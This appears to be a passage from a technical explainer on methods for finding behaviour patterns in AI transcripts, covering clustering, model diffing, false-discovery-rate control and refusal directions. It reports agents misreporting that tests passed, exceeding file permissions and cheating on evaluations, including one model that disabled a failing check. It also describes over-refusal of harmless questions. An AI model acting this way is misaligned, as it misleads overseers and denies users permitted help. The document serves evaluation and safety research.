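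Cluster sizes don't reliably show how common a behavior is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and differences in the model's wording can split one behavior across several clusters. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10 percent of conversations on Claude.ai cover multiple topics. For counting, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and then using clusters to see what each category contains.

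Clustering also handles rare episodes poorly. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behavior is absent.

### The same failures under three descriptions

An invented example shows how much the choice of description matters. An office agent makes six tool calls that fail:

| Call | Task | Error message | What went wrong |
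|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payroll | File not found | The agent guessed the file's name |
| 2 | Payroll | Permission denied | The agent guessed a folder, which belonged to another team |
| 3 | Payroll | File not found | The setup script had not copied the files |
| 4 | Travel | Permission denied | The setup script had set the wrong access rights |
| 5 | Travel | File not found | The agent guessed the file's name |
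| 6 | Travel | Permission denied | The setup script had set the wrong access rights |

Grouping the transcripts by what the agent was working on gives the clusters {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Grouping them by which error occurred gives {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}, and grouping them by why the call failed gives {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 6}. All three groupings are accurate, and the algorithm could separate the clusters cleanly in each case.

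The third grouping is the most useful for repairs because it shows that half of the failures come from the agent's guessing and half from the setup script. But it doesn't separate out possible tool misuse. It puts call 2, the only call in which the agent tried to open something that belonged to another team, with two harmless guesses. Finding that call would take a fourth question, about whether the agent tried to exceed its authorization.

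The third description is also the hardest to get right. The transcript contains the exact error message but may not contain the reason for the failure. Calls 1 and 3 produce the same message, and the evidence that distinguishes them might be in the setup script's log. A model that reads only the transcript could easily write "the agent used the wrong file name" for both. The resulting cluster would then be named after a cause that the model had guessed.

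### Letting a model do the grouping

Docent, Transluce's tool for analyzing agent runs, can use a language model to group episodes instead of measuring distances between embeddings. According to Transluce, the current method starts with a language model reading each transcript separately and answering a question about it. One of its example questions is whether the agent tried to access files that don't exist and, if so, what it tried to access and why. A model then receives all the answers at once, with an instruction such as "Cluster these file-access failures by root cause."

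Unlike clustering by embeddings, this grouping step includes an instruction about what should count as similar. Embeddings might separate "guessed the file's name" from "assumed a path without checking" because the wording differs, but a model instructed to group by root cause could put them together. It could still be wrong about the causes, since it relies on the first model's answers.

An older Docent workflow also began by having a model check every run against a rubric, and Docent then clustered the results. Transluce no longer recommends this as a primary workflow but keeps the instructions online for people with saved searches. It doesn't explain the change beyond pointing to the replacement, in which a coding agent writes a script called an Analysis Plan. The script combines database queries with steps in which a model reads transcripts or earlier answers.

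The new format does have some practical advantages. A query can select tasks on which one model succeeded and another failed, and the next step can then compare the two runs directly. Transluce used this approach to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents working in a command line. The script can also reuse the group names from one step as fixed options in another reading of every transcript, which turns a loose grouping into labels that people can check and count.

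This approach takes a lot of compute on large collections, because a model has to reread every transcript for each new question. In the standard version, the grouping step also has to fit all the answers into one call. Transluce's worked example uses 100 transcripts, while Clio can process a million conversations.

### Building a catalog of agent misbehavior

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to sort agent misbehavior into kinds, and it uses both clustering and model-based grouping. Its dataset contains 252,557 sessions collected over six weeks from two agent programs. Claude Code is used for programming, and OpenClaw is used mainly for personal and office tasks. The researchers reserved 10,000 sessions from each program to study what the agents did and kept the rest for building tests.

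Agent sessions need more preparation than chats. In OpenClaw, people wrote only 31 percent of the messages labeled as the user's. The software around the model generated the rest, such as reminders and scheduled prompts. A pipeline that identifies what the user wanted without separating these from human messages could group sessions by their automatic messages.

Min and colleagues followed Clio's approach to group the sessions by subject matter. A model wrote a short phrase for the domain of each of the 20,000 sessions and another for the type of task, and k-means sorted each set of phrases into 20 clusters. To group behaviors, they instead had one model extract possible misbehavior from the sessions, along with the evidence for it, and a stronger model group equivalent findings into candidate families. The researchers then hand-picked the families that recurred and that a program could locate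 from visible events in the record.

The final catalog has 28 families. Thirteen concern actions, such as leaking a password or calling a command that doesn't exist. Ten concern responses to failure, such as repeating a failed call unchanged. The other five concern claims, such as reporting that tests passed when the model never ran them.

The catalog covers only misbehavior that leaves a visible trace. An agent that opened a permitted file for an improper purpose might leave none, so that kind of misuse could be common and still be missing from the catalog. The search rules can also leave out members of a family. For example, one rule was meant to find agents that installed a software package and failed to record it in the project's list of dependencies. The first version required the agent to edit that list later in the session, which excluded every agent that never edited it. After the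 system corrected the rule, matching sessions rose from 3 to 32.

Min and colleagues used such rules to build tests for other models. A program searches the remaining sessions for possible cases, and a language model confirms them. The system cuts each session just before the agent's mistake and gives the earlier part to the model under test, which writes the next turn. Three judge models score that turn from 0 to 5, and it passes if the average is at least 4.

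Nine leading models passed 26.7 percent of the time on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 33.5 percent. Every test starts from a point where some agent had already gone wrong, so these rates don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. A response can also fail without showing the misbehavior being tested. Min and colleagues classified 57.0 percent of the failures as avoiding the misbehavior but not meeting the rest of the scoring guide, and 38.1 percent as showing it. With the average pass rate, this implies that roughly 28 percent of all responses in these tests showed the misbehavior.

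The test also ends after one turn. The models passed only 0.6 percent of the time when the right response was to request the log of a failed job and wait before changing or retrying anything. A model that retried first would fail, even if it would have read the log afterward and solved the problem.

The pass rates are better suited to comparing models on identical situations. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best overall, but it passed only 27.8 percent of the tests that required applying a correction given in an error message, compared with 57.8 percent for Kimi-K3. A small gap would be harder to interpret because some of the test cases are doubtful. Two annotators checked 100 test cases against the original sessions, and both confirmed the misbehavior in 84.

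### Cheating in agent evaluations

If researchers already know roughly what they are looking for, they can use a rubric instead of clustering. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, did this in 2025 to find out whether agents had cheated on its evaluations. It defined cheating as violating the evaluator's intent, whatever the model's own intent (NIST, 2025). For example, an agent that finds the answer online hasn't demonstrated the skill the test was supposed to measure.

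CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the method. Several language models read each transcript, using a list of known kinds of cheating for that test, examples of what does and doesn't count, and a category for anything else. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and the published results include cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

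They found few such cases. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a secret string. GPT-5 found an answer or a walkthrough online in three attempts, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in one. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix real faults in software. Across 498 of its tasks, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code in which someone had already fixed the fault. Another model, o4-mini, passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly solving the problem. In one of these, the fault was a failing internal check, which the model disabled.

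Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their tries at certain tasks. No guess succeeded, so an evaluator who looked only at scores would miss this behavior. CAISI says its tool may have missed cases, so the true numbers could be higher. The number of tries each model had also differed on some tests, so the raw counts don't show which models cheat most.

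CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, then reading the flagged transcripts and tightening the rubric. False alarms fell substantially when the reviewers also received the intended solution to each task. CAISI reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it later contributed these lessons to a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute.

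A rubric gives each label a fixed meaning, so it is better than clustering for counting known behaviors. But any behavior the rubric doesn't list has to go in the "other" category. Clustering the cases in that category would be a sensible way to combine the two methods.

### Clusters that match no familiar category

One clustering algorithm can also find clear groups where another finds none. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what changed inside a model as it settled on an action. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid, and it wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers clustered the model's activations, averaged over each sentence of reasoning, rather than written descriptions.

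HDBSCAN, one of the algorithms the researchers tried, looks for dense regions and can leave isolated points out of every cluster. It labeled 77.1 percent of the sentences as noise, so the researchers used a version of k-means with 12 clusters for their main analysis. K-means has to assign every sentence to a cluster, so a developer who saw only its result would not know that most of the sentences lay outside any dense group.

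Okcu and colleagues then compared the 12 clusters with labels for each sentence's function, such as reading the grid, working out a move or stating a conclusion. Across 20,366 sentences, the normalized mutual information between clusters and labels was 0.131, on a scale from 0 (the cluster gives no information about the label) to 1 (the two groupings match exactly).

A perfect score was unlikely with 12 clusters and four labels. But if the clusters were equal in size, the labels were equally common, and each cluster contained only one label, the score would still be about 0.72 under the usual formula. Some of the mismatch may come from the labels, which a language model assigned. Only 32 percent of the sentences it labeled as self-checking were labeled correctly.

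The clusters still contained some information. One accounted for 14.0 percent of the sentences where the model settled on its action, compared with 5.9 percent of sentences at similar positions elsewhere in the same reasoning. Several clusters were also more common where the model changed its preferred move, but this was true whether it switched to a better move or a worse one, so the name "noticing an error" would not fit them. Okcu and colleagues refer to the clusters by number in their quantitative analysis.

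This was one small model in an artificial setting, and activations may cluster less neatly than written descriptions do. But a developer can run the same check on any set of transcripts by using a second algorithm, or the same one with a different k, and seeing which groups still appear. Agreement with labels that people assigned separately is stronger evidence that a cluster's name is accurate.

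### From similarity to cause

Even a stable and well-named cluster shows only that its members are alike under the chosen description. For example, Min and colleagues grouped responses from nine models by the first action taken and compared responses to the same situations. Responses that began by writing a to-do list passed 4.6 percent of the time, while the others passed 30.8 percent on average. The gap appeared for every model.

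Min and colleagues report an association between writing to-do lists and failing the test, but they don't claim that planning makes agents behave worse. The test scores a single turn, so a model that spends that turn on a list may have had no chance to do the right thing next. Models may also tend to write lists when they are already confused. The researchers could test for a causal effect by removing the to-do tool and seeing whether the same models passed more often.

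CAISI found models cheating on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws. On one task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server unresponsive, but it sent the server endless random data instead. Grouping the cases by model could suggest that some models are more inclined to cheat, but grouping them by task shows that many occurred on a few tasks with loopholes that several models found, which suggests that the test's design contributed. CAISI's instructions also didn't state that the agent must use the specified flaw. Closing the loopholes, stating the rule and running the same models again would show how much of the behavior depended on the test.

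## Testing whether a proposed pattern is real

A cluster named "refusals about fatal doses" can't be right or wrong until someone turns it into a prediction, such as the earlier claim that the assistant refuses more than half of all harmless questions containing the word "lethal". The reviewer needs to test that claim on new questions, not on the 1,000 conversations in which they noticed the word.

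Suppose the reviewer writes 20 new questions of this kind and the assistant refuses 16. The null hypothesis is that the pattern doesn't exist, which here means the assistant refuses at most half of such questions. If it refused exactly half on average, it would refuse 16 or more out of 20 only about 0.6 percent of the time. This figure, 0.006, is the p-value, the chance of evidence at least this strong if the null hypothesis were true. A small p-value supports the pattern, but much less if the reviewer also tried 50 other words.

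### Scoring a hypothesis on new prompts

Model diffing is the search for systematic differences between two models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning or two releases of the same product. Its hypotheses have the form "model A does X more than model B". They are convenient to test because both models can answer the same new prompts, with model B's replies as the contrast set.

Kempf and colleagues use a judge for this. The judge reads a hypothesis, a prompt and the two replies in random order, without knowing which model the hypothesis favors. It picks the reply that shows the behavior more strongly, or neither. Two measures follow:

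frequency = prompts where the judge picked a reply / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the judge picked the predicted model / prompts where the judge picked a reply

A hypothesis that predicts nothing would have an accuracy of about 50 percent, because the judge would be guessing between two models.

Earlier work combined the two measures by subtracting wrong picks from right ones, which can hide large differences between hypotheses. For example, a hypothesis that applies to 50 of 500 prompts and is right every time scores 50. One that applies to all 500 prompts, with 275 right and 225 wrong, also scores 50. A developer worried about a rare but dangerous behavior would want the first hypothesis, but the combined score doesn't distinguish it from the second.

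A hypothesis can also be true but useless, so Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate each one from 1 to 5 for interestingness and abstraction level. Interestingness is how valuable the difference would be to a practitioner if it were real. Abstraction level ranges from 1, for claims about particular words or punctuation marks, to 5, for claims about broad tendencies, such as how a model handles uncertainty. Both ends of the abstraction scale have drawbacks. "Model A uses the | character more often" is easy to test but reveals little about behavior, while "model A produces better responses" is too vague to act on.

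### Two sources of hypotheses

Kempf and colleagues compared two pipelines for generating hypotheses. One clusters descriptions of how paired replies differ and summarizes each cluster as a hypothesis. It picks the model that shows the behavior more often in the cluster as the predicted one, and drops the cluster if that model accounts for less than 65 percent of the descriptions.

The other pipeline adapts a toolkit from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The toolkit passes each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses an SAE to divide the model's activations into 65,536 features, most of which have a written description such as "mentions of dogs". It keeps each feature's highest activation in the text. To compare two sets of texts, the toolkit counts how many texts in each set activate each feature and selects the features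 with the largest differences. A language model then summarizes these features as hypotheses.

The reader can be a different model from the one under study, so the toolkit also works on models whose internals are secret. Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models and found that it pointed out ambiguities in the user's question about 20 percentage points more often.

The toolkit can also look for features that occur together. In 10,000 examples of the training data for Tulu-3, an open model, features for mathematics and lists in the prompts co-occurred with a feature for hope in the responses. The cause was a stock phrase, "I hope it is correct", in the answers to some math problems. Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts that varied five properties of those problems. Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase when a problem had several parts and a named character,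 and it sometimes did so even for coding questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, built on the same base model, never used it. These results are much stronger evidence than the co-occurrence alone, because the prompts were new and the researchers controlled how they differed.

The toolkit can only find concepts in the SAE's dictionary. About 4,000 of the features have no description, possibly because Goodfire, the company that published the SAE, removed many harmful ones. That could make harmful behavior harder to find.

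Kempf and colleagues ran both pipelines on replies to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and tested the hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts. One comparison was between Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and the version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. These are some of the hypotheses about the fine-tuned version:

| Pipeline | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency | Interestingness | Abstraction |
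|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| Language model | Gives much shorter replies | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| Language model | States false or invented information | 71.3% | 39.1% | 3.33 | 5.0 |
| SAE | Gives harmful or counterintuitive advice, often as an oversimplified or overconfident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 | 5.0 |
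| SAE | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | 91.1% | 9.0% | 4.33 | 3.33 |

The harmful-advice hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts, and the judge picked the fine-tuned model all 17 times. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 80 percent. This hypothesis is still the most important finding in the table for safety, but a developer who sorted the hypotheses by frequency would see the one about short replies long before it.

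The SAE pipeline worded almost the same idea more broadly, which raised the frequency to 17.2 percent and the interestingness from 2.67 to 4.33. Because these scores depend partly on the hypothesis's wording, they are a poor guide to how common or serious the behavior is.

Across this and two other comparisons, the pipelines had similar accuracy and frequency overall, but the language model pipeline consistently produced more abstract hypotheses. The difference was clearest in the comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The language model pipeline's hypothesis was that the newer version "uses tables to present organized and structured information", which had an abstraction score of 3.0. The other pipeline's hypothesis was that the newer version used more of the pipe and hyphen characters that mark out a table, which scored 1.33. Both were right, as a text search showed that tables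 had increased from 0.7 to 13.9 percent of replies, close to the 11.4 percent frequency that the judge gave the first hypothesis.

Jiang and colleagues had reported a clearer advantage for SAEs, which found larger differences than their language model baselines at between a half and an eighth of the cost. The two results don't really conflict, because Kempf and colleagues improved the language model pipeline before comparing it and used different measures. The lower cost is still a reason to use SAEs on large collections, especially since one set of feature activations can be reused for many comparisons.

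### Differences that never reach the output

In a harder test, Kempf and colleagues used a version of Gemma-2-9B-it that some of them had helped fine-tune in earlier work to assume its user is a woman. Both pipelines failed to detect this assumption. The pipelines reported instead that the fine-tuned model gave shorter and more repetitive replies, which was true but a side effect of the training.

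The fine-tuning had worked, since the model assumed a female user when Kempf and colleagues asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But a language model classified only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to elicit this assumption. The researchers sampled 200 replies to each of these 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7 percent of the replies assumed a female user, and the two models didn't differ significantly. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

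The judge was also unreliable on this question. Two replies about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but the judge labeled only one of them as assuming a female user. A better clustering method would not have fixed either problem. An empty result from model diffing therefore applies only to the prompts used, and a developer who suspects a particular hidden behavior needs to write prompts that could reveal it.

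Another option is to compare the models' internals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but learns one dictionary for the activations of two models. They reserved some features for each model alone to make differences easier to find, and found one in Qwen3-8B for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions and one in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering with these features changed the models' replies as expected.

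On artificial data where the true differences were known, reserving features helped the crosscoder find more of them, but it usually also produced more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than having to check a false alarm. That is reasonable if someone checks every alarm, but the share of false entries matters a great deal if the list goes straight into a report on a model's behavior.

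### How many reported patterns are false

In their work at Google DeepMind, Madras and colleagues measure this share with the false discovery rate. For one list of reported patterns,

false discovery proportion = false patterns on the list / all patterns on the list

and the proportion is zero if the list is empty. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of this proportion over many repetitions of the whole search. A method that keeps the FDR at 10 percent can therefore still produce a list of seven patterns in which two are false, as long as such lists are uncommon enough.

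Madras and colleagues tested five common ways of using a language model to search for patterns. The simplest was to ask the target model to describe its own behavior. Two others sent it prompts from fixed categories. The remaining two, adaptive red teaming and an "investigator agent", chose new prompts based on earlier replies. None of the five used a statistical test.

The searches covered five tasks:

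- **Word count:** For which dishes does a model write longer recipes in one language than another, English or French?
- **Hedging:** On which topics does a model avoid words that express uncertainty?
- **Cats:** When does an image model favor certain coat colors?
- **Handedness:** When does an image model mostly draw right-handed people?
- **Symmetry:** Which half-finished patterns can an image model complete as a mirror image?

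Nobody has a list of a model's true patterns, so the researchers tried to replicate each reported one with 100 new queries. They then used the replication p-values to estimate the false discovery rate (FDR), the share of reported patterns that are false. If a pattern is false, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of the false patterns should have p-values above 0.5. For example, if 3 out of 10 reported patterns have p-values above 0.5, they would estimate that about 6 are false.

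Madras and colleagues report false discovery rates (FDRs) from about 0.4 to nearly 1 for the five methods. Some results on single tasks were much better. Adaptive red teaming had an FDR of 0.08 on the recipe task when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the search, but 0.83 on the same task with Gemini 3.5 Flash. A developer therefore can't assume that a method with a low FDR in one setting will have a low FDR in another.

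The false patterns often sounded plausible. One search, based on self-description alone, produced the prediction that GPT-image-2 would fail to mirror dense patterns, such as mazes and snowflakes, or patterns on dark backgrounds. In the replication, the model succeeded 99 times out of 100. One pattern that did replicate was that an image model drew orange cats more often when the prompt described a gentle cat than when it described an aggressive one.

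### A filter that controls the rate

The standard way to control the FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a looser limit on p-values when more of them are small. But its guarantee holds only if the tests are independent or related in certain ways. That is hard to ensure when a language model generates each hypothesis based on earlier results, and when hypotheses about "lethal", "fatal" and "overdose" may all concern the same behavior.

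*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) introduced a version called e-BH that works no matter how the tests are related. It replaces the p-value with an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the money left after betting one dollar against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect a profit, so a large payout is evidence against it.

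One formula for converting a p-value into an e-value is

E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where the researcher chooses κ between 0 and 1 beforehand. With κ = 0.5 this becomes E = 0.5/√p. For a true null hypothesis, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 0.5/√p over that range is exactly 1. The 16 refusals out of 20 had a p-value of 0.006, which gives an e-value of about 6.5.

To apply the filter to K hypotheses with a target rate α, the researcher ranks them from the largest e-value to the smallest. The filter accepts the top k, where k is the largest rank at which

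k × (the k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α

Suppose there are ten hypotheses and the target is 10 percent, so the condition is k × E ≥ 100. In one list, two hypotheses have p = 0.0001, so E = 50, and the other eight have p = 0.01, so E = 5. In a second list, one hypothesis has p = 0.0001 and the other nine have p = 0.01.

| Rank k | E, first list | k × E | E, second list | k × E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
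| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | **100** | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| … | 5 | … | 5 | … |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 50 |

The first list reaches 100 at rank 2, so the filter accepts the two strongest patterns. The second list never reaches 100, so the filter accepts nothing, even though its strongest pattern has the same evidence as the strongest on the first list. The two strong patterns on the first list help each other get accepted, because a false pattern raises the false discovery proportion less when it is accepted with others than when it is accepted alone.

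*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives a short proof of the guarantee. If the filter accepts k patterns, each false one adds 1/k to the false discovery proportion. The acceptance rule requires E to be at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most αE/K. Since E averages at most 1 for a false pattern, each false pattern adds at most α/K on average. There are at most K false patterns, so the expected total is at most α. The proof makes no assumptions about how the hypotheses are related.

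This generality makes the filter strict. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would accept all ten patterns on both lists. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH often has an FDR far below its target, so it discards true patterns it could have kept. Madras and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying the e-values by a factor that preserves the guarantee.

### The cost of the filter and how DISCO reduces it

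Madras and colleagues added the filter to each of the five search methods, using half of the queries to find hypotheses and half to test them. On average, this lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10 percent target, but the methods also made 36 percent fewer true discoveries. Part of that drop comes from having fewer queries for the search and part from the strict threshold.

The filter can still be worth using. On the text tasks, the investigator agent reported an average of 7.5 patterns per run without the filter, of which 4.0 replicated, and 3.2 with it, of which 3.0 replicated. A developer using the filter would therefore lose an average of one pattern per run that replicated, but avoid more than three that did not.

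The filter worked less well on the image tasks. For self-description on the handedness task, the FDR remained at 0.29. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the hypotheses were too vague to test properly. The mathematical guarantee assumes valid p-values, which vague hypotheses may not have.

Their own method, DISCO, recovers some of the lost discoveries by testing during the search. In each round, a language model either proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one, and the target model answers a batch of new queries. The system fixes the statistical test for each hypothesis before the first batch and multiplies the e-values from each round, which is valid for e-values but not for p-values. In the example above, a hypothesis with p = 0.01 in three rounds would reach an e-value of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The filter would accept it even if the other nine had no support.

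With DISCO, researchers also don't have to allow for more hypotheses than the search tests. The recipe task allowed 900 queries in batches of 30, so a search could test at most 30 hypotheses. The ordinary filter has to use K = 30 even if the search tests only 10 and uses the remaining rounds for repeats. The condition then becomes k × E ≥ 300, and neither pattern accepted from the first list would pass.

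Using the actual number of hypotheses would break the proof, because that number may depend on the evidence. For example, a search might stop adding hypotheses once a false one looked strong. To limit this, DISCO shows the language model that chooses the next hypothesis the earlier hypotheses, how often each was tested, and whether the evidence for each is weak, moderate or strong, but not the target model's replies. DISCO also stops testing a hypothesis after three rounds, or earlier if its e-value reaches 50 or falls below 0.99. With these rules, the researchers could simulate how a false hypothesis would behave and adjust the filter to match. The guarantee then held with a probability of about 97 percent on average. A variant of DISCO also shows the language model the exact e-values and replies, and the published results average the two versions where both were run.

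DISCO found an average of 7.1 true patterns per run on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks, compared with 4.4 and 4.1 for a similar method that had to fix the number of hypotheses in advance. DISCO's false discovery rate (FDR) was about 1 percent or less. But on the symmetry task, it found only about one true pattern per run, slightly fewer than the investigator agent with the filter.

A much simpler rule, which accepted any hypothesis as soon as its e-value reached 10, did almost as well. This limits the chance of error for each hypothesis but not the FDR. The rule found 7.9 true patterns on the text tasks and 5.9 on the image tasks, also with an FDR of about 1 percent. But it exceeded the target FDR in a simulation where real patterns were rare. Dangerous behaviors in a well-trained model are probably rare too, so a guaranteed limit on the FDR is more valuable when testing for them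 than the text and image results suggest.

### What a pattern has to pass, and what can slip through

Even a pattern that passes a strict test may be partly wrong. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) combines model diffing with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, targeting a false discovery rate of 5 percent. One language model proposes a hypothesis from some of the replies to a group of related prompts. Another is given the hypothesis and held-out replies, without being told which model wrote them, and scores how well each reply fits one or the other of the models being compared. Generating and testing a hypothesis costs about nine cents.

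Pope and colleagues tested the pipeline on cases where the right answer was known. They instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis identified the persona, even though the prompts were about other personas.

It also found an unplanned effect of editing ten facts in a small Llama model. The edited model tended to describe entertainers as political figures connected with Albania or the Soviet Union. One of the edits was about Tirana, the capital of Albania.

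But the test rewards any description that helps tell the two models apart, which favors long hypotheses that combine several differences. One accepted hypothesis described a model as prone to narrative asides, sweeping or contradictory claims, and occasional support for problematic statements. If the asides alone were enough to identify the model, the whole hypothesis would pass even if the claim about problematic statements were false. A developer who cares about that claim would need to test it separately.

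The choice of prompts also matters. Pope and colleagues examined a Llama model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On prompts about personality and values, the pipeline accepted none of its 135 hypotheses. On prompts that asked the model to complete factual sentences, it accepted an average of 10 out of 50, mostly about vague or incorrect answers. The first result is some evidence that the pipeline rarely accepts false hypotheses, but someone using only those prompts would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

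To see how far a pattern extends, Pope and colleagues also test each accepted hypothesis on groups of prompts other than the one it came from. They measure how often the scores put a pair of replies, one from each model, in the right order, where 50 percent is chance. For a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the average on personality prompts was 74 percent within the original group and 69 percent on the others. Most of what the hypotheses captured therefore extended beyond a single topic.

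The replications by Madras and colleagues don't include such a check. The same language model ran the search and wrote the 100 new queries, and the researchers warn that a pattern may hold only for one way of generating prompts. For example, if a model always phrases its questions about lethal doses like exam questions, the refusals might depend on that style, and new questions from the same model would still replicate the pattern. A simple way to check for this would be to have a nurse or a different model write the test questions.

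## Finding internal features that go with a behavior, with refusal as the case

Suppose tests on new questions confirm that an assistant refuses most harmless requests containing the word "lethal". This pattern predicts refusals but doesn't show what happens inside the model when it refuses. To look for internal features that go with refusal, researchers compare activations on refused and answered requests, then test what they find by steering and ablation. This requires full access to the model, so most of the research uses fairly small open models.

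### From activations to a direction

The researcher first chooses the two groups of requests, which can be small. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed each of their directions from 32 refused prompts and 32 answered ones. To check that this was enough, they drew groups of that size 100 times from a pool of almost 20,000 prompts and compared each direction with the one for the whole pool. The usual measure for such comparisons is

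cosine similarity = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

where u · v means multiplying the matching numbers in the two directions and adding up the results. It is 1 if the directions point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For example, the direction (3, 0, −4) has length 5, so its cosine with (1, 0, 0) is 3/5 = 0.6. The small groups had an average cosine of 0.96 with the whole pool. Two random directions would usually score close to zero, because real activations have thousands of numbers.

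The next choice is which token to read the activations from. Chat software puts markers around the user's message, and the last marker comes just before the reply. Joad and colleagues read the activations at this last marker, when the model has processed the whole request but has not yet written anything. Reading them later would make it hard to distinguish a cause of the refusal from the effect of having written "I cannot".

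The researcher also has to choose a layer. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, computed a direction at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how far each request's activation lay along it. They looked for the widest gap between the refused and answered groups and found it at layers 11 and 17. Because this search covers many layers, the final test needs held-out prompts.

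If r is the chosen direction, scaled to length 1, and x is an activation, the two interventions are

steering: x + αr

ablation: x − (x · r)r

where α sets the strength. In the earlier three-number example, the average activation was (5, 1, 2) for declined requests and (2, 1, 6) for answered ones, and r is (0.6, 0, −0.8). For the declined average, x · r is 1.4, and ablation gives (4.16, 1, 3.12). For the answered average, x · r is −3.6, and ablation gives (4.16, 1, 3.12) again. The two averages are now identical, so later layers can't use them to tell the groups apart.

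As a control, researchers repeat the intervention with random changes of the same size. In one test from *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026), researchers asked Gemma-2-9B-it 50 harmless questions while holding 250 SAE features at levels typical of harmful requests. The model refused 8 of the questions, and in one reply it called learning a language "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". When the researchers used random features instead, the model refused in none of 150 trials.

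The length of the added vector also matters. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that even adding a vector in a random direction could disrupt refusals if the vector was longer than the activation itself.

### Scoring SAE features

A researcher with a sparse autoencoder can also search its dictionary for features that go with refusal. A feature fires on a prompt if its strength is above zero at the chosen token. Joad and colleagues rank features by

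score = share of refused prompts on which the feature fires − share of answered prompts on which it fires

Suppose there are 50 refused prompts and 50 answered ones. A feature that fires on 45 refused prompts and 5 answered ones scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A feature that fires on 48 refused prompts and 44 answered ones scores 0.96 − 0.88 = 0.08. The second feature fires on more of the refused prompts, but it scores lower because it also fires on most of the answered ones. It might respond to question marks, for example.

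The dictionaries that Joad and colleagues used for Gemma have 16,384 features per layer, so some features will score well by chance. If every feature fired on a random half of the prompts, about 30 would score 0.3 or more with 50 prompts in each group. A score of 0.8 would be practically impossible by chance, but researchers should recompute lower scores on new prompts.

The score also ignores how strongly a feature fires. To test whether the ten highest-scoring features cause refusal, Joad and colleagues averaged those features' dictionary vectors and used the average to steer the model. The model refused more often as they increased the steering strength. Random sets of ten features had much weaker and less consistent effects.

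### When every refused request is harmful

If every refused prompt is harmful and every answered prompt is harmless, the standard contrast can't distinguish a feature that only responds to harm from one that controls refusal, because both get the same score. Zhao, Huang and colleagues point out in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that the separation between the two groups of prompts could reflect harmfulness, refusal or a mixture.

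To separate the two, researchers need harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. Imagine activations with just two numbers, the first for harm and the second for refusal:

| | Model refused | Model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | (4, 3) | (4, 0) |
| Harmless requests | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |

Subtracting harmless answered requests from harmful refused ones gives (4, 3), which reflects harm more than refusal. Subtracting answered requests from refused ones within either row gives (0, 3), which reflects only refusal.

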